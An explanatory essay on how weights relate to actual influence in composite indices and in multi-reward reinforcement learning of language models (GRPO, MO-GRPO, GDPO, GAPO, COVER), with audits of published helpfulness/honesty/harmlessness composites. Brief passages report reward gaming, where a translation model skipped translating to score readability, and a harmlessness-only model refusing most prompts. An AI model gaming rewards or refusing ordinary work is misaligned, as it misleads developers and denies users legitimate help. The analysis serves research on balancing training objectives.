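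They also argue that weights in a sum depend on units, while real importance doesn't. If protecting species matters more than GDP, that is true whether GDP is in euros or in millions of euros. In their example, one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP, or 100 euros per head in a country of a million people. If the developers divide each variable by its highest value, 100 million euros is 0.1% of the highest GDP, but 100 euros is 0.31% of the highest GDP per head. To keep the same trade-off, the weight on GDP per head has to be about a third of the weight on total GDP. Measured influence depends on which countries are in the sample, so it isn't quite what an expert means by importance either.

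Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, also object to weights that come only from the data, such as Nguyen's. They cite David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. This objection has less force against recalculated weights, because the developers choose the target influence. Even so, two developers with the same values would end up with different trade-off rates if they ranked different countries.

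### When every unit has the same score

If all five students have 90 for participation, an auditor would find that it has no influence and might suggest dropping it. But the trade-off rate still applies, so a student who stops attending next term will lose the stated number of points. Dropping participation would be a mistake if all five attend because it counts.

A criterion that barely varies is more awkward, because developers can give it influence by rescaling. Suppose four students have 90 for participation and one has 89. Min-max normalisation turns that one-mark difference into the full range from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the student with 89 would need 60 more exam marks to make up for it, the whole gap between the best and worst exams in the class. Participation would now have a larger variance than the exam (0.16 against 0.11), so an auditor who looked only at influence might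 see nothing wrong.

### When new units join

A sixth student, F, joins the class with 60 in the exam and 70 in coursework but only 28 for participation. With equal weights on raw marks, the covariance share of participation rises from 0.03 to 0.53, and that of the exam falls from 0.81 to 0.40. Each mark is still worth a third of a point in the final grade, and the other five students finish in the same order as before.

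This supports the trade-off reading, since a teacher can announce a trade-off rate before term starts but can't know the influence until the marks are in. But the rate stays the same only if the scale does. With min-max normalisation, adding student F widens the range of participation from 10 marks to 62, so one participation mark is worth about one exam mark instead of six. Student A then falls behind student C, although neither student's marks have changed. Fixed end points, such as 0 and 100, prevent this.

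### When a small weight comes with a strong correlation

Enrolment had a weight of 0.11 in the 2009 Human Development Index, but its correlation ratio was 0.81. The definition of that ratio involves "fixing" enrolment, which means learning its value. Someone who knows a country's enrolment also knows a lot about its life expectancy, literacy and income.

In the simplified version of the index, every pair of standardised criteria has a correlation of 0.74. Countries one standard deviation apart on enrolment differ by an average of 0.77 on the index. Enrolment itself contributes 0.11 of that, and the criteria that tend to rise with it contribute the other 0.66. For GDP, the average difference is 0.83, of which GDP itself contributes 0.33.

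A government that raises its rescaled enrolment score by 0.1 and changes nothing else gains 0.011 on the index, while the same rise in its rescaled GDP score gains it 0.033. The weights are therefore the right measure for a government deciding what to work on, and the correlation ratios would mislead it. A reader who wants to know whether countries near the top have high enrolment needs the correlation ratios, because the weights would be misleading.

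Developers therefore do better to choose weights as trade-off rates, which they can control, and then measure influence and report it as a fact about the units. Experts who divide 100 tokens by importance haven't stated any trade-off rates, so the weights in the audited indices may also be wrong as trade-off rates, and no audit of influence would reveal this.

### Influence on ranks

People who read league tables mostly look at positions. Influence on positions needs its own measure, because a criterion's share of the variance can be a poor guide to it. Suppose an index ranks 100 countries on two uncorrelated criteria with equal weights. On the first, 99 countries score 1 and one scores 0. On the second, the scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.1. The first criterion accounts for about 92% of the variance of the index, but its only effect on the ranking is to put one country last. The second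 decides the order of the other 99.

Rolland and Cugliari (2020), in *Sensitivity index to measure dependence on parameters for rankings and top-k rankings*, propose one for the weights as a whole. They draw many sets of weights at random, rank the units under each and calculate the variance of each unit's rank across the draws. With m units, the index is

RSI = 1 − 12 × (sum of the rank variances) / (m(m² − 1))

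The index is 1 if the ranking never changes and 0 if it depends entirely on the weights. In one of the paper's examples, one of three units always comes first and the other two swap places half the time. The rank variances are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the index is 0.75. The paper reports 0.25 and attributes three quarters of the variation to the weights, but by its own formula the share is one quarter.

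Rolland and Cugliari report index values for the OECD's Better Life Index, which lets users choose their own weights for eleven criteria, of 0.927 for the full ranking of 34 countries but only 0.245 for first place, which two countries win about equally often. For the top 20 universities, the value is 0.845 in the Shanghai ranking and 0.673 in the QS ranking. These values may be too low. The paper describes drawing the weights from a "uniform" Dirichlet distribution with parameters of 1/p, where p is the number of criteria. A uniform Dirichlet distribution has parameters of 1. Using 1/p favours lopsided weights, which would make rankings look more fragile than they are. Rolland and Cugliari recommend the index only for comparing rankings with each other.

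The index also can't show which criterion is responsible. A developer can find out by removing one criterion, or changing its weight by a set amount, and counting how many places the units move. The result depends on the level of the index. When Kovacic replaced equal weights with statistical ones in the environmental component of the Social Progress Index, countries moved 4.49 places on average within that component but only 0.51 places in the whole index.

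Athanassoglou (2013), in *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons*, calculates the share of plausible weights that put one unit ahead of another. In his example, one unit scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other scores 4, 3, 2 and 1.5. With equal weights the second leads by 2.625 to 2.5, which looks close. If each weight must stay at or above 90% of its original value, only 9% of the possible weights put the first unit ahead. If any weights are allowed, 46% do.

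### What developers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to publish both numbers. A table could list enrolment's weight beside its correlation ratio, and explain that the weight is how much a country's index score rises per point of enrolment, while the ratio measures how well enrolment predicts the index. This would leave the ranking unchanged and make the two numbers harder to confuse.

Merging criteria changes the ranking. In the dean's second index, teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. If she averages teaching and administration into one criterion and weights it equally with publications, the squared correlations with the composite are 0.54 for publications and 0.46 for the merged criterion. A point of publications is now worth two points of teaching instead of one. That is reasonable if teaching and administration both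 reflect a single trait, such as diligence. If they are separate duties, she has halved the credit for each relative to publications only because staff who do well at one tend to do well at the other.

Developers can also adjust the weights a little without aiming for an exact target. The European Skills Index has three pillars, for developing skills, activating them and matching them to jobs. With equal weights, the pillars' squared correlations with the index were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.41. The developers then raised the weight on matching to 0.40 and set the other two at 0.30. The European Commission's trainers present this adjustment as an example in the same course that teaches that weights aren't importance coefficients.

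#### Rules that limit compensation

Some formulas let strengths make up for weaknesses less fully than a weighted sum does. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna give the example of a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. Its arithmetic mean is 6.7 and its geometric mean is 4.9. If it gains a point on water and loses one on sanitation, the arithmetic mean stays at 6.7 but the geometric mean falls to 3.4.

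By Decancq and Lugo's formula, the trade-off rate between two criteria in a geometric mean is the ratio of their weights times the inverse ratio of their scores. At equal weights, a small gain in sanitation raises the index about six times (8.6/1.4) as much as the same gain in water. The weights set the trade-off between percentage changes, so at equal weights a 1% rise in one score makes up for a 1% fall in the other. In *Measuring Well-Being Over Time*, Mazziotta and Pareto (2018) discuss another option, subtracting a penalty for unbalanced scores. At the extreme, an index can equal a country's lowest score, in which case the weights have no effect.

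Munda and Nardo argue that developers who want weights to mean importance must use rules based on Condorcet's pairwise comparisons. They developed these rules into a full framework in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries* (2009). For each pair of countries, each criterion gives its whole weight to the country that does better on it, whatever the margin. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate this with three countries and five criteria, with a weight of 1/3 for solid waste and 1/6 each for GDP, unemployment, income disparity and crime. Country C beats both A and B on unemployment, waste and disparity, so it wins both comparisons by 2/3 to 1/3. A beats B by the same margin, and the ranking is C, A, B. B's GDP is more than twice C's and A's is 25% above C's, but each gets the same 1/6 for beating C on GDP.

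Saltelli and colleagues overstate the case when they say that weights in this method "are truly measures of importance". If three criteria have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, any two of them together outweigh the third. Apart from ties, the criterion with 0.02 therefore decides as many comparisons as it would with a weight of 1/3. And if teaching and administration always put the dean's staff in the same order, they decide every comparison together and publications have no effect. Pairwise rules remove the effect of unequal spreads but not the effect of correlation.

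Pairwise comparisons can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The developers then need a further rule, such as choosing the order with the most total support. Rules based on ranks can also be unstable. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna show a points system in which removing the last of four units reverses the order of the other three.

#### Showing the criteria separately

The pillars of the Sustainable Society Index conflict strongly, so they are obvious candidates for separate reporting. A country's total is a poor guide to how it does on any one pillar, and readers who saw the pillars side by side would at least notice that few countries do well on all of them.

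Decancq and Lugo describe a middle course, in which developers accept a range of weights and rank one unit above another only if it scores higher under every set of weights in the range. Some pairs then stay unranked. This is useful only if the range is fairly narrow, because 134 of the 329 American metropolitan areas in a study they cite could come first under some choice of weights.

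## Experiments in training language models on several rewards at once

Auditors can only observe existing scores, but researchers who train language models can run experiments. They can add up the scores on several criteria, train a model on the total and see which criteria improve. Since 2025, several teams have done this repeatedly from the same starting model, changing only how they combined the criteria.

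### The advantage

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or a second model gives each one a rating, called a reward, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. With several criteria, each answer gets several rewards, and developers usually add them up.

One widely used procedure is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often between four and sixteen. GRPO adds up the rewards of each answer to get its total, R, and standardises the totals within the group:

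A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

A is the answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The effect is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Here is an invented group of four translations of the same sentence, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage | Advantage if each reward is standardised first |
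|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | −1.24 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.69 | −0.89 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 0 |

D, the least accurate translation, has the largest advantage because readability has a standard deviation four times that of accuracy and so dominates the total. If the developers standardise each reward before adding them, C has the largest advantage because it is second best on both criteria.

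### What the advantage correlates with

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. Their Theorem 1 gives

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = cov(Rᵢ, R) / (σᵢσ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ that of the total. This is the criterion's correlation with the composite, and its square is the squared correlation that index auditors use. Subtracting the mean and dividing by one number for the whole group doesn't change any correlation, so the advantage has the same imbalances as the total.

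Their toy case has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a variance of 1 + 25 = 26, so the rewards' correlations with the advantage are 1/√26 = 0.20 and 5/√26 = 0.98. Measured by squared correlation, the second reward has 25 times the influence of the first.

Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results, as in the last column of the table. In the toy case, both correlations become 1/√2 = 0.71. Rescaling a reward, for example from 0–1 to 0–100, no longer affects which answers score highest.

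Ichihara and colleagues first tested this on a multi-armed bandit, a simulated row of slot machines on which a learner tries to find the best arm. The bandit had 50 arms, each with a fixed quality, and three rewards that measured this quality with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, which made the two negatively correlated. In five runs with different random seeds, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

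This experiment is weaker evidence about balancing criteria than it seems, because all three rewards favour the same arm. If the learner tries the arms evenly, the arm's quality explains about 9% of the variance in the plain total and about 84% after standardisation. MO-GRPO therefore does better here mainly because it reduces the influence of a very noisy reward, and the experiment doesn't test how it handles conflicting criteria.

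### Translation

The two rewards do conflict in the translation experiments. Ichihara and colleagues trained models with about three billion parameters to translate from English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability (jReadability). GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. The table gives the results for Llama.

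| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability at the expense of accuracy, partly by not translating at all. One output paraphrased the English source in English and scored 0.99 for readability. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, also favored readability over accuracy.

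The spread of the scores fits this result. On the test texts, Llama's readability scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.23 depending on the type of text, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for accuracy. These figures measure the spread across translations of different texts, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a group.

However, the win rate doesn't follow the two rewards closely. For another model, Qwen, MO-GRPO won 88.8% of comparisons, although its accuracy was the same as the untrained model's (0.67) and its readability was only 0.01 higher. Either the translations improved in some other way, or the judge was responding to features that neither reward measures.

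In a second experiment, on translation into Chinese, 68.7% of Llama's outputs weren't in Chinese after GRPO training, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then changed the readability reward to penalise any output in the wrong language. The share of such outputs after GRPO fell to 1.2%, and GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate rose from 71.7% to 74.0%. Most of the difference between the methods had come from a loophole in the readability reward, and closing it worked about as well as standardising the rewards.

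Standardising each group separately may not be necessary either. When Ichihara and colleagues calculated the means and standard deviations once, from older translation data, and kept them fixed, the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. Fixed values also keep the trade-off rate between the rewards constant. Standardising each group changes that rate from prompt to prompt and can magnify a tiny difference, as min-max normalisation did with a single participation mark. The drawback is that the spreads differ between types of text.

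In some tests, standardising changed little. On a larger Qwen model, with seven billion parameters, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without losing accuracy, so there was no imbalance to correct, and MO-GRPO ended within 0.02 of GRPO on both criteria. A test on general instructions used one reward for quality, which tended to favour long answers, and another for closeness to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a developer who cared more about quality might prefer GRPO's result.

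### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardise each reward within the group in the same way, and then rescale the sums across the whole batch of prompts. They designed the method for a different problem, which is that GRPO can give a large lead the same advantage as a small one. Suppose two answers are rated on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first answer passes neither. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one or both. GDPO gives the second answer 0.71 if it passes one and 1.41 if it passes both.

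The first test of the method was on tool calling, in which a model has to call outside software in a set format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and GRPO 30.2%. GDPO produced the correct format in 80.7% of answers and GRPO in 76.3%.

Liu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. A model with seven billion parameters scored 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but 59.7% with GDPO and 60.2% with GRPO on olympiad problems. In programming with three rewards, the pass rates of the two methods were within one percentage point of each other on all four test sets. GDPO had a clearer advantage there in producing programs with fewer bugs and answers that exceeded the length limit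 less often.

Two other teams compared GDPO with GRPO while testing their own methods. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of a programming model on seven rewards. For the two smallest, the average pass rates were 25.95% and 35.40% with GDPO, against 25.96% and 35.59% with GRPO. For the largest, GDPO was 1.6 points ahead. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, rewarded a model for both the correctness and the brevity of its mathematical answers. The model scored 59.3% with GDPO and 60.7% with GRPO, and its answers were about 11% shorter with GDPO. Both scores were well below the untrained model's roughly 65.5%. Each team, like GDPO's developers, had a reason to favour its own method, but the small differences in all three papers suggest that the benefit of standardising depends heavily on the task.

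### The correlations that remain

Standardisation removes differences in variance but leaves the correlations between rewards alone. Theorem 2 of Ichihara and colleagues shows what happens to the K standardised rewards:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

In MO-GRPO, a reward's correlation with the advantage depends on its correlations with the other rewards. When there are only two rewards, each has just one such correlation, with the other reward, so both always correlate equally with the advantage. All of the language experiments in the MO-GRPO paper used two rewards, so they couldn't have revealed unequal influence caused by correlations between rewards.

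With three rewards, correlations can again make a reward's influence differ from its stated weight, even when the variances are equal. In the dean's second index, teaching and administration were correlated and so had more influence than publications, despite equal variances. Negative correlations can almost entirely cancel a reward's influence, as they did for one heavily weighted pillar of the Sustainable Society Index.

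CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's plain total and changes only the divisor. Instead of the standard deviation of the total, it uses the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. In the toy case with standard deviations of 1 and 5, it divides by √2 = 1.41 instead of √26 = 5.10. Every advantage in the group becomes 3.6 times as large, but the correlations with the two rewards are still 0.20 and 0.98, so despite its name, CorrGRPO does not correct the imbalance between them.

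Hu and colleagues prove that, for any one prompt, their method moves the model in the same direction as GRPO. The two methods differ in how far they move it and in how much each prompt counts relative to the others. In the paper's illustration, the reward with the largest scale makes up about 91% of the sum that GRPO divides by. That reward has a squared correlation of 0.96 with the total under either method.

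Their results were nevertheless better than GRPO's in most tests. They trained software agents to complete a user's tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data, with one reward for completing the task and one for resisting the attack. On one benchmark, a model with seven billion parameters scored 42.0% on a measure combining the two before training, 31.4% after GRPO and 47.9% after CorrGRPO. On another, the largest model did slightly better with GRPO (80.3% against 79.6%). CorrGRPO's gains can't come from a better balance between the criteria within each prompt, because that balance is the same in both methods.

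RDPO, which Bai and colleagues published in 2026, does adjust for correlations between the rewards. Hu and colleagues describe it as rescaling the rewards by their quantiles and then whitening them before adding them up. Whitening turns correlated scores into the same number of uncorrelated ones, each with a variance of 1. The textbook method multiplies the standardised scores by the inverse square root of their correlation matrix, which reduces the weight of scores that overlap with others.

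For the dean's criteria, this form of whitening would give teaching and administration each 0.77 times the weight of publications. The squared correlation with the total would rise from 0.23 to 0.33 for publications and fall from 0.66 to 0.57 for each of the other two. This would only reduce the difference, whereas the inverse-covariance weights used to recalculate indices would make all three squared correlations equal.

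### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The methods above combine the rewards and then calculate one gradient, the set of small changes to the model's parameters that would raise the total fastest. Other methods calculate a separate gradient for each reward and then combine the gradients. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness with PPO, an older training algorithm. GAPO first rescales the gradients, in its simplest version to the same length, and then looks for a mixture that improves every reward.

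The table gives the average scores on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. MGDA is the same kind of search without the rescaling.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Both, with MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| Both, with GAPO (equal lengths) | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness made the other far worse, so the two rewards conflict strongly on these prompts. The model that Li and colleagues trained only for harmlessness refused to answer most prompts. GAPO scored about two points higher than MGDA on harmlessness and no lower on helpfulness.

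The reward models that produced these scores also supplied the training rewards, so part of any gain could come from exploiting flaws in those models. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o also rated GAPO highly on both criteria. When Li and colleagues set unequal preferences, a plain weighted sum of the rewards did slightly better than their method at weights of 0.2 and 0.8, but worse when the preferences were closer to equal.

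ORPG, the method of Fang and colleagues, partly evens out the lengths of the gradients when they point in similar directions. When the gradients conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other. The table gives averages over three test sets for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three training runs for each method.

| Training | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
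| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

GDPO's gain in harmlessness over GRPO was 0.02, less than the variation between runs. ORPG's gains were much larger, but balancing the gradients accounts for only part of them. When Fang and colleagues switched off both of ORPG's rules and just added the gradients, the scores were 5.19 and 6.70, so harmlessness was already well above GDPO's. Adding the gradients is nearly the same as adding the rewards, which suggests that this part of the gain came from how they scaled the advantages or limited the size of each update.

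The gradients for the two rewards also pointed in broadly the same direction during most of training. That may be because the training prompts were general instructions, for which an answer can usually be both helpful and safe. How much the criteria conflict depends on the prompts, just as a criterion's influence on an index depends on which countries are in it.

### What a training outcome measures

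Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, connect the covariances in an index to what a model learns. If training takes one small step towards a higher composite score, the average of each reward changes by approximately

step size × the reward's covariance with the composite

with the covariance calculated among answers to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. A reward with a positive covariance rises and one with a negative covariance falls, whatever its nominal weight. Air quality in the city index had a weight of 0.3 and a negative covariance, so a model trained on a composite like that would get worse on that criterion.

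In a test on following instructions, the helpfulness reward had almost no covariance with the composite, and the covariance was negative for 42% of the prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 during training, while the reward for obeying constraints rose by 0.19. The rule did not predict other declines, such as the one in mathematics, where accuracy peaked at 0.50 and then fell to 0.36 although its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang point out that the rule covers only a single step, and the covariances change over the many steps of training.

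To find out whether the other rewards had caused the fall, they trained the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on accuracy alone. It finished at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they also rewarded clarity and conciseness. The two runs differ only in which rewards the composite contains, so comparing them gives causal evidence that an audit cannot provide.

The result depends on the model as well as the composite. With the same rewards and training procedure, a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved on all three criteria under eight of the ten methods tested. One criterion fell while another rose in 19 of the 30 training runs on three models, and 18 of those 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models.

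The difficulty of a criterion also affects its influence. Liu and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model equally for a correct answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Keeping answers short is much easier to learn than solving competition problems. When they cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME with GRPO changed by less than half a percentage point. Overlong answers became clearly more common only at a weight of 0.25.

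An audit of the finished model would miss most of the length reward's influence. With a smaller model, nearly every answer earned this reward within about 100 training steps. When all the answers in a group earn it, it has no variance and can't affect the advantage, so an auditor would conclude that length hardly mattered, even though GRPO training had cut the share of overlong answers on AIME from 91.5% to 10.8%. Similarly, an audit of grades would miss the effect of participation marks if every student attended because attendance counted.

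A criterion may fail to improve because its weight is too small, but also because the model can't learn it, the reward measures it badly, or the model already gets the highest score the reward can give. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, conciseness started at its maximum of 1.0, so its score couldn't rise. Comparing two ways of combining the same rewards rules out some of these explanations, but comparing the final scores of different criteria within a single run rules out none of them.

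Developers can respond by changing the formula instead of the weights. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. In training with GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight of this conditional reward then steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a developer would expect.

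Lu and Jiang instead adjust the weights during training. Their method, COVER, raises the weight of any reward whose covariance with the training signal falls below a target, and never makes a weight negative. With a high target for accuracy, the weight on accuracy grew to 74% of the total, and final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44 while conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER could not prevent a faster collapse in a summarisation task. Plain weighting had shortened the summaries in that task from 44 tokens to about 4, and the coverage score had dropped from 0.24 to 0.05.

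## Scores that combine helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers also add up scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness after training, to rank models or choose between answers. The combined score works like a country index, with models in place of countries, so the same measures of influence apply.

There doesn't seem to be a published audit of how much each criterion influences a score that combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The nearest thing is an audit of how much each task influences the score on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that measures how much coding agents speed up existing software in 498 tasks. The benchmark combines the speedup ratios with a harmonic mean, in which each task adds 1 divided by its ratio to a sum, and a larger sum means a lower score. The formula gives all tasks equal weight, but a task with a ratio of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while a task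 with a ratio of 0.00134 adds about 746. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), one such task made up 33.6% of the sum for Claude Opus 4.5, and the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8%, depending on the submission.

### Published composites

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 do state weights for these criteria, and some print enough sub-scores for a reader to do the audit.

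*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 400 messages from people whose options are limited in ways they don't mention, such as a migrant worker who can't leave an employer. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The composite gives 3/8 to comprehension (whether the model worked out the person's situation), 3/8 to capability (whether the person could follow the advice), 1/8 to tone and 1/8 to honesty about what the model doesn't know. The first three criteria together come close to helpfulness. The composite excludes harm, which is scored separately.

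Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, used one measure for each of the three criteria:

average = (helpfulness + honesty − share of unsafe answers) / 3

Helpfulness is the percentage of comparisons the model wins with GPT-4o as judge. Honesty is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones. The average weights helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness equally, and it subtracts the share of unsafe answers, so safer models score higher. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026), by the same team, uses this average again.

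Li and colleagues developed GAPO, a training method that balances the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness. To compare methods on two sets of test prompts, they averaged the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

None of these papers gives the influence of each criterion. The figures below are calculated from their printed sub-scores and listed in the same order as the weights.

| Composite | Units | Weights | Standard deviations (sample) | Covariance shares | Squared correlations with the composite |
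|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranmanesh and colleagues: comprehension, capability, tone, honesty | 15 models | 0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.73, 0.82, 0.81, 0.92 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.13, 0.14 | 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 |
| Kashyap and colleagues, 2025: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | 20 variants | 0.33 each | 25, 22, 11 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.86, 0.03 |
| Kashyap and colleagues, 2026: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | 24 variants | 0.33 each | 24, 21, 12 | 0.48, 0.44, 0.08 | 0.77, 0.80, 0.10 |
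| Li and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts: helpfulness, harmlessness | 8 methods | 0.50 each | 5.3, 7.3 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.04, 0.49 |
| Li and colleagues, HH-RLHF prompts: helpfulness, harmlessness | 8 methods | 0.50 each | 5.2, 5.4 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.37, 0.42 |

#### When every criterion follows the strength of the model

In the *HearsayBench* composite, the four covariance shares are close to the weights, but each criterion alone predicts the total almost perfectly. Honesty has a third of capability's weight but nearly the same squared correlation with the total. Models that do well on one criterion also do well on the others, as rich countries did in the 2009 Human Development Index. The weights therefore hardly matter to the ranking. Equal weights would only swap two adjacent models among the 15, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude-Sonnet-4.6.

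Iranmanesh and colleagues deliberately left harm out of the composite because, in an average, fluency could make up for unsafe advice. Across all 15 models, the average harm score (where higher means safer) has a correlation of 0.95 with the composite. Without the four weakest models, the correlation is 0.70. Their observation that harm doesn't track the composite is therefore only partly right.

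Leaving harm out of the composite was still a good decision. If harm had been added with the same weight as comprehension, 3/11 of the total, the order of all 15 models would have stayed the same. Kimi-K2.6 is second on harm and fifth on the composite, and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 is third on harm and eighth on the composite. Readers can see these differences only because harm has its own column.

#### When harmlessness varies less

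In the two papers by Kashyap and colleagues, harmlessness has a third of the weight in the average but accounts for 4% to 8% of the variance. In the 2025 paper, helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.75, so they tend to raise or lower the average together. Harmlessness correlates at −0.17 with helpfulness and 0.04 with honesty, and its standard deviation is about half of theirs.

Two variants with very different safety records can get nearly the same composite score. A DeepSeek-7B variant tuned for honesty gave unsafe answers 31.44% of the time, while the corresponding LLaMA-2-7B variant did so 2.13% of the time. DeepSeek still scored slightly higher overall, 48.91 to 48.69, because it was 25 points better on honesty and 5 points better on helpfulness. That result is correct for an equally weighted average, but it is sensible only if a total of 30 points on the other two criteria makes up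 for 29 more unsafe answers in every hundred. I doubt that many people who read "equal weights" would agree to that trade.

The 20 rows are five systems in four variants each, so they aren't independent. Two rows with very few unsafe answers account for about three quarters of the variance in harmlessness. The direction of the result is fairly clear, but the 4% could easily have been 10% with a slightly different set of systems.

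Both papers also include older training methods with some sub-scores missing, which the average counts as zero. One method, RAHF, has only an honesty score, 87.44, so its composite is 29.14. Zero is the worst possible score for helpfulness but the best possible score for the share of unsafe answers. The calculations above exclude these methods.

#### When two methods decide the result

Li and colleagues' eight methods include one run trained only for helpfulness and one trained only for harmlessness, neither of which anyone would deploy. Helpfulness and harmlessness seem to conflict only when these two runs are included. With them, the correlation between the two criteria on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts is −0.55, and helpfulness has a covariance share of 0.18. Without them, the correlation is 0.89 and the share is 0.44.

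The test prompts matter too. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the same eight methods give helpfulness a share of 0.47.

#### Very small comparisons and changing weights

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) gives each of four versions of a small model a "Combined Alignment Score", the unweighted mean of two rates: the share of harmless responses to 50 harmful prompts and the share of helpful responses to 50 ordinary prompts. A single response therefore moves the score by one percentage point. With only four versions, a correlation between the two rates would be almost uninformative.

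*Pragma-VL* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, has no fixed weights. A judge model reads the query and the set of answers and picks one of five pairs of weights for helpfulness and harmlessness. The pairs are 1.0 and 0.0 (for a completely harmless query), 0.7 and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.0 and 1.0. This is a reasonable way to rank answers to the same query, but it makes the average weight of harmlessness depend on the mix of queries. If 80% of queries got the first pair, 10% the middle pair and 10% the last, harmlessness would have an average weight of 0.15.

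### A constructed example

The published tables are too small and too specific to show each step clearly, so this example uses invented data. Ten models have scores from 0 to 100 on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the developers average each model's three scores with equal weights. The standard deviations are 12 points for helpfulness, 6 for honesty and 3 for harmlessness. The correlation is 0.6 between helpfulness and honesty, −0.3 between helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0 between honesty and harmlessness.

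| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Covariance share | 0.695 | 0.312 | −0.007 |
| Squared correlation with the composite | 0.851 | 0.687 | 0.001 |
| Squared correlation after standardising | 0.469 | 0.711 | 0.136 |
| Standardised weights for equal correlations | 0.440 | 0.082 | 0.478 |
| The same weights for raw scores | 0.175 | 0.065 | 0.760 |

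Under equal weights on raw scores, harmlessness has almost no influence on the ranking. Its small variance adds slightly less to the composite's variance than its negative correlation with helpfulness removes. A model's harmlessness score alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the model ranks near the top or the bottom.

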